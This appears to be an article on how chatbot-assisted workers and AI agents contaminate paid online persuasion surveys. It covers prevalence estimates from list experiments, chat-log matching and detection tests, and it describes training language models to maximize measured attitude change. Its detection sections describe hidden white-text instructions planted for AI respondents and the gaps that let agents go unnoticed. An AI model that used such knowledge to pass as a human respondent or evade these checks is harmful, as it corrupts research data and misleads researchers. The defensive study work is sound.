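# Chatbot-assisted and automated respondents in online measurements of attitude change

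## Paid survey panels, measured attitude change, and the ways a machine can answer

Much of what researchers know about persuasion comes from people who answer surveys for money. A panel is a pool of such people, recruited by a company that sends them studies. Prolific, CloudResearch Connect and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) are among the best known. Researchers use panels to measure how much a message changes opinions. These measurements assume that an answer reflects the respondent's own knowledge, beliefs, experience or behaviour. *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses* (Aung, 2026) describes this assumption for surveys in general. It can now fail in a new way, because a respondent can ask a chatbot what to answer or leave the whole survey to a program. Contamination is the presence of answers produced wholly or partly by a machine in data meant to come from people.

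### One question, asked twice

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of attitude change in a paid survey panel. A worker on Prolific first rated agreement with a British policy proposal, scored as the mean of three items from 0 to 100. Software then matched the worker with either a language model or a human persuader, without revealing which. The two typed to each other for a median of 14 minutes and six turns, where a turn is one message from the worker and one reply. The worker then rated the proposal again.

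Suppose one worker's rating goes from 40 to 55. The argument may have caused the rise, but so may second thoughts, a careless slider or a wish to please the researcher. To tell these apart, researchers assign some workers at random to a control group. Here the control group also held a conversation, with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral, non-political subject, and rated the proposal before and after like everyone else. The treatment effect is the gap between the groups:

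treatment effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the control chat

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes any influence that affects both equally. By this measure, ordinary Prolific workers acting as persuaders moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the language models moved it by 8.2 points more than the workers did. The researchers' statistical model also adjusted for the first rating, the policy and the number of conversations the person had already held.

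The definition does not require a first rating. In a post-only design, researchers ask for the opinion once, after the message, and compare the groups. In a pre-post design, they ask both before and after. Asking twice makes the estimate more precise, because people start from widely different opinions and a message moves them only a little. If the two ratings correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first removes a share *r*² of the variance in the second. With *r* at 0.8, 36% of the variance remains, so a study needs roughly a third as many participants for the same precision.

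Researchers were long reluctant to use pre-post designs because the first question might change the answer to the second. It could prime people to think about the subject or make them want to look consistent. It could also reveal the study's purpose and produce a demand effect, a shift in answers that comes from guessing what the researcher hopes to find. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies and found that pre-post designs gave much the same effects with considerably more precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated the comparison with six classic political science experiments on three kinds of sample. They also found a gain in precision, but the effects were slightly smaller. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* counts 88 works that, by January 2025, had cited the 2021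 paper solely to justify such a design.

These comparisons rely on the same person answering both times. When a worker gives the first rating and a chatbot gives the second, the "change" is the difference between a person's opinion and a model's output, and the first rating no longer makes the estimate much more precise.

### Why haste pays

Panels usually pay a set fee for a completed study. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour, so a fifteen-minute survey at that rate would pay £3. A worker who finishes it in five minutes earns the equivalent of £36 an hour and can start another. Prolific acknowledges in *Failed attention checks*, a help page for researchers, that real people often look for shortcuts and may skip whatever seems unnecessary to read.

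Some paid workers take longer than they have to. In an earlier set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid a fixed fee and let workers stop after two turns of conversation. The workers averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which the researchers took as a sign of interest. This is decent evidence that most of the workers weren't rushing, but weaker evidence about automated participants, since a program can keep up a nine-minute conversation with almost no effort from its owner.

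Attention checks, the traditional defence against haste, are questions with a known right answer that careless respondents tend to get wrong. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* permits two sorts: instructional checks, which tell the reader to choose a particular option, and nonsensical questions, which have only one sensible answer. Both catch people who haven't read the text. A chatbot processes all the text it receives, so these checks are unlikely to catch it. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* describes this weakness.

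Workers also risk little money by consulting a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their Prolific records. Workers used ChatGPT in only about 1% of submissions, but researchers approved 99.6% of those for payment. In 60 of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, the study's ban on AI was visible in the chat log, and researchers approved all 60.

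### The rating as a reward

A measure of persuasion can also serve as a target. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used one this way with people. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 Prolific workers, promoted those estimated to shift ratings the most, and later offered the winners a bonus per conversation of £15 multiplied by their effect relative to the AI's. If someone replaces the human persuader with a language model and uses the score to adjust the model, the result is a persuasion optimizer, a system trained or selected to produce the messages that score highest on measured attitude change.

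Developers can train the model directly on the score. They collect many conversations, rank them by how far the ratings moved, and train the model to imitate the highest-ranked ones, or they raise the probability of each message in proportion to its score. Alternatively, they can train a second model, a reward model, on the recorded conversations and ratings to predict the score from the text, then use its predictions in place of people's ratings. This is far cheaper because the reward model can grade thousands of draft messages that no panel member will ever see. The 2025 experiments used both methods, fine-tuning models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and, separately, training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change and pick the best of at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. The 2026 team withheld most of its transcripts partly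 because, with persuasion outcomes attached, they could be used for this kind of training.

Contaminated ratings cause different problems when attitude change is used to estimate a treatment effect than when it is used as a reward. A treatment effect is a difference between groups, but a reward is often calculated from a single conversation, with no control conversation to subtract. Suppose a worker honestly rates a policy at 30, talks to the persuader, and then asks a chatbot for the final rating without showing it the conversation. The chatbot returns 70. Similar swings occur in the control group, so on average they cancel out of the difference between groups, although the machine answers still dilute the measured effect. When the change is used as a reward, the persuader is credited with 40 points that its messages did not cause.

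### Six routes to a machine answer

Persuasion researchers most need to know, for each survey response, whether a person read the message and whose attitude the rating records. Both depend on how a machine was used to produce the response, and the traces left behind also vary with the method.

Workers use chatbots for bounded responses as well as free text, even though moving a slider takes only a second. Bounded responses are answers chosen from a space fixed in advance, such as a rating, a choice or a number. Among the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found in chat logs, 57.5% involved free text and 52.6% involved bounded responses, with some overlap. In 55.1%, ChatGPT had supplied content for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. The researchers could see what ChatGPT offered but could not confirm what the workers finally entered.

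**Pasting one free-text item.** Many studies ask workers to explain their rating in a text box. A worker who pastes only that question into a chatbot and sets the slider unaided has probably read the message, and the rating is the worker's own. Only the explanation is unreliable, unless the study uses it for something else. In parts of the 2025 experiments, some persuading models received the worker's written explanation to tailor their arguments. If a chatbot had written that explanation, the model would have tailored its arguments to reasons the worker never held.

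A worker may paste only the question and rating scale into a chatbot and ask for a number. Because the prompt omits the persuasive message, the rating records the model's default answer to the policy question, perhaps influenced by what the chatbot has stored about its user. The rating would look the same whether the worker read the message carefully or not at all.

A worker can paste the message and the survey item into a chatbot together, which takes no more effort than pasting the item alone if both are on one page. The model then processes the argument before it answers, but the worker may not have read any of it. The rating therefore records the model's response to the message. Because that response can differ between the treatment and control groups, it counts toward the measured treatment effect as if it were a person's.

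Sehgal and colleagues' published tallies sort assisted answers by subject and format, not by whether the chatbot received the message along with the rating item, so we can't use them to estimate how common each of these two routes is. Under their codebook, if a worker pastes only the study's material, with no question to answer, the classifier does not count the chatbot as having supplied a response, even if it gives a useful summary. A worker who reads that summary and then sets the slider gives a human rating, but of the chatbot's paraphrase.

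A single submission can mix several of these. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the log held only one exchange with ChatGPT, which suggests that the respondent got help with a particular item. In such cases, a person could have given the first rating and a model the second.

**Relaying a whole conversation.** When the study consists of a dialogue, the worker can pass the persuader's messages to a chatbot and send back its replies. The persuader then adapts its later messages to a model's objections, so the transcript is contaminated, and the rating may be too. The worker may skim the messages and may still set the final slider personally, in which case the rating records a human attitude towards an exchange between two machines. To keep AI-generated text out, the 2026 team disabled copying and pasting for all participants. That makes relaying laborious, though a determined worker could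 retype the text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) also mentions assistants that follow what is on the screen, such as Google's Gemini Live, which need no pasting.

**Handing the survey to an agent.** An AI agent respondent is a language-model system that reads and completes a survey with little or no human involvement. Rilla and colleagues describe such a system as working through the consent form, questionnaire and open questions in a browser, and able to return control to its owner when it meets an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA. No person reads the persuasive message. The model produces the ratings before and after it, so the difference between them reflects the model's response to the argument or, if the worker has told it to answer as someone with particular views, the response it produces for that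 character.

**Scripted bots** are programs that fill in surveys by fixed rules or at random, and they long predate chatbots. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, they could easily handle multiple-choice and rating items, but researchers expected open questions to expose them. Nobody reads the message, so the rating records no attitude. Bots that click at random do so in both groups, which adds noise and pulls the measured effect towards zero but does not systematically make a message look persuasive.

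### How researchers have classified the problem

The political scientist Sean Westwood warned in 2025 that language models might pose an existential threat to online surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that he and others had conflated three things. In LLM-assisted responding, human respondents use a language model to help with answers. In simple agentic completion, a person gives an autonomous agent a survey link and the agent fills in the survey. The third is an agent that is embedded in a managed panel and takes part in study after study without human involvement. They argued that evidence for one is not evidence for another. An agent that completes an isolated survey has not built up a credible account history or evaded the checks that panels run on devices, past behaviour and unusual patterns across submissions.

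The distinction is useful regardless of its source, but the claim about difficulty calls for more caution. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, as they disclose, and they published the reply themselves after the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected it. The scheme also fits persuasion studies loosely in two places. Rothschild and colleagues say assisted answers are typically responses to open-ended items, but about half the assisted submissions in the chat logs included ratings or other bounded responses. And an agent does not have to build an account history if a real worker lets it use an established account.

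According to Prolific's *Methodological justification pack*, the company invites 13% of the applicants on its waiting list, passes 55% of those, and requires a live video selfie and a government identity document. These checks establish who owns an account and make false accounts hard to open, but they provide little evidence of who or what fills in a survey six months later. The company's guidance on reviewers' concerns describes two further kinds of check for this, one for AI-written answers and one for an agent or script completing the study.

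Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, divides the field differently, into full delegation, partial mediation and spillover. Rilla and colleagues set out the same three categories in 2025, and a journal version followed as *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. They define partial mediation as selective use of a model for parts of a task, and full delegation as handing over the entire study. They treat the two as parts of one continuum with no clear cutoff, which suits the relayed conversation because it falls somewhere in the middle.

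| Route | Did a person read the message? | Whose attitude does the rating record? | Rothschild and colleagues | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free-text item pasted | Probably | The worker's | Assisted answer | Partial mediation |
| Rating item pasted alone | Unknown | The model's, without the message | Assisted answer | Partial mediation |
| Message and rating item pasted | Not necessarily | The model's, after the message | Assisted answer | Partial mediation |
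| Conversation relayed | In passing, if at all | The model's or the worker's | Assisted answer | Between partial and full |
| Survey handed to an agent | No | The model's, or an assigned character's | Agent given a link | Full delegation |
| Agent living in a panel | No | The model's, or an assigned character's | Embedded agent | Full delegation |
| Scripted bot | No | Nobody's | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |

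Both schemes put the first three rows in one class. That is reasonable for general purposes, but the rows differ in a persuasion study. The first is a valid rating, the second is a rating that cannot depend on the message, and the third is a rating that may reflect a machine's response to the message.

Lin also ranks settings by risk, with text-rich tasks at the top, browser-based cognitive tests as an emerging weak point, and supervised or identity-vetted settings lower down. A typed debate on Prolific is both text-rich and identity-vetted, so the ranking alone isn't enough to judge the risk to such a study.

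Spillover occurs when people change their own behaviour because they suspect that AI is present, or because AI has already changed their habits. Rilla and colleagues describe three forms: participants expect a model in the study and adjust to it, carry over ways of writing and thinking from earlier use, or come to regard using a chatbot as acceptable. For example, a worker who suspects that their chat partner is a program may discount every argument the partner makes. A filter for machine answers will not catch this, because a person still read the message and chose the rating. More visible checks may make the problem worse by reminding honest participants that AI may be present. In experiments published in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided one such reminder by not asking workers whether they thought their partner was an AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question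 could have affected the later ones.

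## How often workers use chatbots, by their own report and by their chat logs

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked paid workers on a research platform about their chatbot use, and 34% reported using a language model to help them answer open-ended questions. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article for Stanford's business school, the platform was Prolific and the sample was about 800 people. About a quarter of the workers said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than one in ten said they did so very often. The researchers had promised that admitting AI use would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies.

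Workers most often said they used chatbots because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also said they used one when a study's instructions were unclear. Rilla and colleagues also list translation, saving effort and getting advice on how to earn the most from a task. Workers are probably more willing to admit wanting better wording than wanting to finish sooner, so they may have underreported the less flattering reasons. Those who never used AI tended to say that using it would be inauthentic or would harm the research.

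Newer members of Prolific, men, Black workers, Republicans and people with a college education were more likely to report using AI. In a persuasion study, random assignment balances such differences between the treatment and control groups, but it doesn't help with comparisons between subgroups. If Republicans use chatbots more than Democrats do, an apparent difference in how much the two groups' attitudes changed could partly reflect chatbots' answers.

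Zhang and colleagues also compared text generated by language models with human responses from three earlier studies. Those studies had finished before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so people almost certainly wrote the responses. The machine text was more uniform and more positive, especially in answers to sensitive questions about social groups. People wrote more concretely and with more emotion, and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The team compared wholly human text with wholly machine text, so a paragraph that a worker drafted and a chatbot tidied would presumably fall somewhere between. They did not compare ratings, so the findings are only suggestive about those.

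### Asking without making anyone confess

Workers may under-report chatbot use if admitting it could lose them work, whatever researchers promise. Sehgal and colleagues tested for this in July 2026 with 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They asked 504 of them directly whether the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study" was true, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, a method that estimates how common a behaviour is without revealing who does it.

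In a list experiment, respondents see several statements and report only how many are true of them, never which ones. One group sees three harmless statements. Another group sees the same three plus the sensitive one. Someone who answers "two" has admitted nothing. But because chance decides who sees which list, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both groups' averages, and any gap must come from the sensitive statement:

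share who have used AI = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages were 1.34 and 1.20, for example, the gap of 0.14 would mean that 14% of respondents had used AI.

A person who reports that all four statements are true reveals that the sensitive one is true, so researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to be true together. Sehgal and colleagues ran two pilots and built each list from one statement that many workers endorsed, one that some did and one that few did. The harmless statements on one list were about abandoning a study in the past 30 days, joining one at a scheduled time, and making choices about money in the most recent one. Only about 1% of respondents reported that all four statements were true. The team also used a double list, in which everyone answered two different sets of harmless statements, with the sensitive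 statement added to one of them at random. They then averaged the two resulting estimates.

The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 11.3% of respondents who admitted chatbot use when asked directly. The researchers concluded that there was no clear evidence that anonymity increased reporting. That is fair, but the list experiment was less precise than the direct question. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 9.7% to 18.7%, compared with 8.7% to 14.3% for the direct question, even though it had four times as many respondents. It could therefore have missed a moderate amount of concealment.

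Careless answers also distort the estimate. Counts picked at random average 1.5 on a three-statement list, where the options run from 0 to 3, and 2 on a four-statement list. Because of this 0.5 difference, each person who answers at random counts as half an AI user. If one respondent in twenty did so, the estimate would rise by about two points, which is most of the difference between the two results. Sehgal and colleagues made respondents complete a worked example correctly before starting, but excluded nobody for answering too quickly or for getting the example wrong at first.

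The 2026 figures are less than half of Zhang and colleagues' 34%, which is odd because chatbots had become better and more familiar in between. Part of the gap may come from wording. Zhang and colleagues asked about help with open-ended questions, while the 2026 survey asked about using chatbots to "help complete" a study. A worker who once had ChatGPT smooth out a sentence might say yes to the first question and no to the second. The samples also differed. The 2026 survey went live during the British morning, so 71% of its respondents lived in the United Kingdom. It also had too few workers with under 100 approved submissions, a group that was more likely to report AI use in the earlier survey. I would not treat either survey's figures as the true share.

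### Matching chat histories to submissions

Sehgal and colleagues then examined what workers had typed into ChatGPT rather than rely on self-report. In an unrelated study in the winter of 2026, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. That summer, the researchers invited them to upload their Prolific records. The invitation didn't mention the earlier donation, and the consent form said only that the researchers might use a coded identifier to connect the answers to prior research records. Of the 767 workers, 425 uploaded their records and 408 had usable ones.

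The researchers compared the start and finish times of each Prolific submission with the timestamps of the worker's ChatGPT messages. They kept submissions of two hours or less that fell within the period covered by the worker's chat history. This left 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of nearly 1,750 per worker. Workers sent ChatGPT at least one message during 12,564 of these submissions, or 1.76%.

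A message sent to ChatGPT during a study may have nothing to do with the study, so the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge each exchange that overlapped with a study. It classified whether the exchange concerned the study and whether ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer any part of it. The classifier marked 7,100 submissions as assisted, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval, 0.72% to 1.32%).

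They counted a submission as assisted whether or not its study allowed AI, so the 1% includes submissions to any studies that invited workers to use ChatGPT. But if a worker supplied the substance of an answer and ChatGPT only edited, translated or reworded it, the classifier recorded usable help but no assisted response. Help with expression was the most common reason that Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave for using AI, so many of their 34% may have been describing help that the 1% excludes. Excluding it makes sense for a persuasion study, because a reworded opinion is still the worker's own.

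The rate did not rise detectably over the three years, even though the models improved a great deal. Workers who completed more studies per day did not use ChatGPT on a larger share of them. Those who used it on studies were mostly heavy users in general, and each standard-deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use was associated with roughly double the odds that a given submission was assisted.

### A third of workers and one submission in a hundred

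Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for assistance on at least one submission. This figure and the 34% who reported using AI in the earlier survey can both be consistent with a rate of 1%, because that rate has a different denominator. A worker counts as a user after a single lapse, however many studies that worker completes honestly. If someone consults ChatGPT on one submission in a thousand, the chance of having done so at least once after 1,750 submissions is 1 − 0.999^1750, or about 83%. In a group with such long histories, a high share of workers will almost inevitably have used ChatGPT at least once.

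Use was also uneven. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and the top 10% accounted for 78.2%. These heavy users completed more studies than average, but not nearly enough to explain their share. Without the 21, the rate drops from 1.00% to 0.40%. The published figures imply that even the 21 used ChatGPT on only about one submission in eighteen. The other workers who had ever used it did so about ten times each on average, and some of their records covered more than three years. Only 13.5% of the 408 workers had assistance on 2% or more of their submissions. A platform could use this concentration to vet workers if it could identify the heavy users in advance.

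The share of submissions is the relevant figure for planning a persuasion study, since each participant usually contributes one. If the study were typical, a sample of 1,000 workers would contain about ten assisted submissions. Many of the ten might involve help with only one answer, because many assisted submissions contained a single exchange with ChatGPT. In assisted submissions with more than one exchange, the time between the first and last messages was a median of 29% of the time the worker spent on the study.

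The share of workers who have ever used a chatbot is also the less certain measurement. About 63% of the 2,500 people in the 2026 survey said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of these weekly users had used it on a study, at least 43% of all workers would have done so, three times the estimate from the list experiment. Forgetting would explain some of the gap, because a list experiment makes it safer to admit something but doesn't help people remember it. The donors were also experienced workers, who had had more chances to use a chatbot on a study. Classification errors also accumulate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless overlaps, a worker with 17 of them would have a 58% chance of being labelled a user by mistake. A trial registered in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) should help explain the discrepancy. Its researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 Prolific workers, ask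 them about their AI use, and compare their answers with keystrokes, copying and tab-switching recorded during the same tasks, some of which measure attitudes.

Published estimates range from 0% to 35%, according to Sehgal and colleagues, and different denominators explain only part of that spread. Most of the estimates come from single studies, and researchers chose some of the tasks, such as summarising text, because they invite AI use. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, by Veselovsky and colleagues, up to 24% of workers used a language model after being asked not to, as Rilla and colleagues note. A rate like that for one tedious writing task is compatible with an average of 1% across everything workers do.

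### How much of this reaches attitude ratings

Persuasion researchers care most about ratings on an attitude scale, which are both subjective and bounded. Sehgal and colleagues have a category close to each of these features. Of the assisted submissions, 55.1% had subjective or personal content and 52.6% had bounded responses. Since 1.00% of submissions overall were assisted, these are about 0.55% and 0.53% of all submissions.

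An attitude rating is both subjective and bounded, so submissions in which ChatGPT supplied one should fall into both categories. The published totals give only limits for this overlap. It is at most 52.6% of assisted submissions, if every submission with a bounded response also had a subjective one, and at least 7.7%, because the two shares add up to 107.7%. A submission in both categories may still contain no attitude rating from ChatGPT. The labels apply to whole submissions, and a worker may have asked for a personal anecdote on one page and the answer to a multiple-choice quiz on another. "Subjective or personal" also covers autobiographical facts and the labelling of supplied material, such as sorting comments by tone, while "bounded" also covers dates, codes and calculated results. The share of all submissions with an attitude rating from ChatGPT is therefore between zero and about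 0.5%.

That ceiling applies to all submissions, including the many that contain no attitude scale. If half of them contained one, the ceiling among those would be about 1%. The base also includes studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of, some of them presumably after a minute or two, with little opportunity to consult anything. Persuasion studies may also run above the average. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, and a quarter of an hour of reading and typing is long by the standards of survey work. (Some of the association with length may be an artefact, because consulting a chatbot takes time and a longer session has more room for a stray message.)

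Researchers cannot use payment records to find the affected ratings. Approval rates were 99.7% for assisted submissions with bounded responses, 99.5% for those with free text, and 99.7% for submissions with no assistance. This is unsurprising for sliders, since the researcher sees only a number, such as 70, which gives no reason for suspicion. Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's optional detector of AI-written answers screens only open-ended questions. Researchers can pay a worker and still drop the data, but they would first have to notice the assistance, and these records show little sign that they did.

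### How far to trust the 1%

The classifier is the easiest part to check. The lead author hand-coded a random sample of 100 of the overlapping submissions and agreed with the model's label on 88 of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76. Validation with one coder and 100 cases is weak, but classifier errors would have a limited effect on the rate. If the model were wrong on 12% of the 12,564 overlapping submissions and every error went in the same direction, the rate would move to about 0.8% or 1.2%. If the classifier had marked every overlap as assistance, the rate would be 1.76%.

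That maximum doesn't count conversations that workers had deleted or had with another company's chatbot. The second gap is serious because 76.5% of the donors said they used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month. If they used those services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different studies, the true rate would be 2%. It would be 10% if they used those services nine times as often as ChatGPT. Sampling only weekly ChatGPT users, however, pushes the estimate up. If the 37% of workers who use ChatGPT less often never consulted it on a study, the rate for Prolific as a whole would be nearer 0.6%. Sehgal and colleagues say the net direction of the bias is uncertain.

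I worry more about who agreed to donate. The researchers compared the 425 people who uploaded Prolific records with the 342 who did not, and found almost identical ChatGPT use, with medians of 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day. This is reassuring about the second donation, but 2,884 people had qualified for the first, and only 767 of them completed that study and handed over their chat histories. Someone whose history was full of pasted survey questions had a good reason to decline a request that came through Prolific itself. Similar overall use of ChatGPT wouldn't rule this out either, because two people can send the same number of messages but differ in how many concern paid studies. The sample also excludes anyone who had left Prolific, or been removed from it, before 2026. A few heavy users did donate, which suggests that embarrassment did not deter everyone.

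The 1% also describes a single platform, which Sehgal and colleagues rank among the highest in quality for recruiting participants, so it is not a reliable estimate for other panels. The records end in February 2026. They show no trend before then, which is some evidence against a sudden rise since, but during that period using AI on a survey mostly meant copying questions into a chat window and copying answers back.

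I think the average rate of chatbot assistance on Prolific up to early 2026 was probably between 0.5% and 3% of submissions. Most of what the researchers couldn't observe would raise the 1% figure, but only a very large gap in their observations would raise it tenfold.

None of this evidence covers AI agents that complete surveys alone, which Rothschild and colleagues rightly treat as a separate question. An agent that runs in a browser through another service leaves no record in a worker's ChatGPT history. The matching depends on a message sent between the start and finish of a study, so it could miss even ChatGPT's own agent if the worker gave the instruction beforehand and left the agent to run. A person who automated an entire Prolific account in this way could appear honest in these records.

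## What detection tests find on live survey platforms

Chat logs record only what workers typed into one company's chatbot. To find machine answers from other sources, including AI agents, researchers look for signs in the survey itself, such as an answer's style, the keystrokes behind it or the respondent's reaction to a hidden trap. Estimates from these tests range from under 1% to more than 40%, depending on the platform and what the researchers counted. Sehgal and colleagues note that the tools are prone to error and produce markedly different results from one another.

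### Summaries written in 2023

In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues paid Prolific workers to summarise a medical paper's abstract of about 400 words in at least 100 words. The instructions didn't mention AI. They chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. It also suits a chatbot because a good summary needs only the abstract, not the worker's own views or experience.

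The team trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognise machine-written text. They trained it on summaries that people had written for an earlier experiment, before chatbots were widely available, and on 1,440 summaries they generated with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The classifier scored 33.3% of the 161 new summaries as more likely than not to be machine-written. Adjusting for its known error rates raised the estimate slightly, to 35.4%.

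The researchers also recorded copying and pasting. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had pasted text and 9% of the rest. It had no information about pasting, so this is good evidence that it was detecting a real difference. But pasting alone would have been a poor measure of chatbot use, because 53% of workers pasted something and the classifier classified nearly half of their summaries as human. Some of these workers may have pasted phrases from the abstract, or reworked a chatbot's draft until it no longer looked like one. In a similar study on Mechanical Turk a few weeks earlier, 89% of workers pasted.

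In a second experiment that month, with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues found three different rates of AI use on the same task. Among workers who were neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it, the classifier estimated a rate of 27.6%, while 15.8% admitted using it. Two strict rules, which flagged people who finished implausibly fast or pasted stray text from ChatGPT's web page, identified 10.9%. Only 11 of the 31 workers flagged by these rules across the whole experiment admitted using a language model.

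These findings all concern written answers. A rating has no writing style to recognise, so anyone looking for machine-made ratings mostly has to rely on what the same respondent did elsewhere in the survey.

### Text that nobody typed

With keystroke records, researchers don't need to judge style. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher and colleagues analysed these records for 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A program in the survey flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed unusually few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked each flagged answer against the keystrokes by hand to determine whether the person could have typed it. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% of participants submitted answers consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding".

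Keystrokes can show that text came from somewhere else, but not where it came from. The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which suggests that they had help. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and their answers on questionnaire scales were less consistent.

The 9% found in the keystroke records is far above the 1% of submissions in which ChatGPT histories showed assistance, although both figures describe Prolific. The chat histories cover studies of every kind, including many that required no writing, whereas the keystroke records cover three studies with written answers and count text pasted from any source, not only chatbots. *Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis* examined four surveys with 3,771 participants and found that between 18% and 35% in each gave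 answers at least half copied from online sources. One question asked what people understood by the term "gene editing", which is easy to look up.

Rilla and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, report a still higher figure for Prolific, with evidently machine-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions to some of their studies. In the case they describe in detail, 45% is the share of pilot participants who copied text, pasted text or both on a page with an open question. That share doesn't measure the prevalence of AI use, because copying a question doesn't show what the person did with it next. Some of the answers obviously came from a chatbot, including overly abstract summaries of all the previous instructions, but others may not have. The researchers say that they offer the case as an illustration, not as a new empirical finding.

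The researchers blocked pasting in the main study and added several tests. Of the participants, 4.7% tried to copy or paste anyway, and 2.7% scored below 0.7 on reCAPTCHA v3, a service that scores from 0 to 1 how human a visitor's behaviour looks. Sixteen participants (1.6%) wrote the word "hazelnut", which the researchers had requested in white text that a program can read but a person cannot see. Only 2 of those 16 also had low reCAPTCHA scores. The overlap should have been much larger if both tests were reliably detecting the same machines, so at least one of them was missing many machines or flagging many people.

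Researchers can estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human answers by running it on answers from before ChatGPT's release. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports such a comparison across seven survey studies, with a significantly higher percentage of answers flagged as AI-generated after 2022 than before. One of the two detection methods also flagged irrelevant answers, which are worth finding but can come from bored people too.

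In a 2026 letter, Westwood and Samuel Frederick used typing speed and pasting to audit a single platform. Rothschild and colleagues objected that the letter included no survey instrument, sampling protocol or analysis pipeline. They also argued that a researcher who applied routine quality controls first would have found a lower rate of AI assistance. If the first objection is right, readers cannot check how many honest people the typing and pasting rules would have flagged, and the letter's rate is weak evidence.

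### Seven platforms and a room of verified people

To interpret a flagging rate, researchers need to know how often real people fail the same tests. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* by giving a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person. They also gave the survey to a range of AI agents and to 893 respondents on seven online platforms.

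The comparison eliminated more than half of the tests. More than 16% of the people in the room failed some of them, so a high failure rate online would have meant little. Agents passed others almost as easily as people did. The researchers kept five tests that fewer than 2% of the verified people failed and that more than 40% of commercial agents with simple instructions failed:

- a typing test, which flags unusually fast or uniform typing, too few keystrokes, or pasting that doesn't look like a person's;
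- a "reverse shibboleth", a set of questions that are too hard for most people but easy for a language model, so that good answers are suspicious;
- an instruction in transparent text to choose an unlikely option;
- a similar hidden instruction for a written answer;
- reCAPTCHA v3.

The team also tracked how respondents used a slider, but this test was not among the final five. It would be the most useful test for a persuasion study because it records how respondents give the rating itself.

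Zhang, Walatka and colleagues classified anyone who failed at least one of the five tests as potential AI. They flagged 2.4% of in-person participants, 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% of MTurk workers recruited through CloudResearch. The rates for the other five platforms fell in between.

### From the flagged share to the true share

A flagged group contains machines that the tests caught and people whom they flagged by mistake. Let *p* be the true share of machine respondents. The detection rate is the share of machines that fail the tests, and the false-positive rate is the share of people who fail them. Then:

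flagged share = *p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The simplest assumption is that the tests catch every machine, as they did with commercial agents given simple instructions. Under this assumption, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%, the true share of machines on Prolific is (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 3.7%. On MTurk it is (41.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 39.5%. The correction lowers the Prolific figure by more than a third but barely changes the MTurk figure, because people wrongly flagged as machines make up a larger part of a small flagged group.

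| Platform | Respondents | Flagged | True share if the tests catch every machine | True share if they catch two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 14.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 18.5% |
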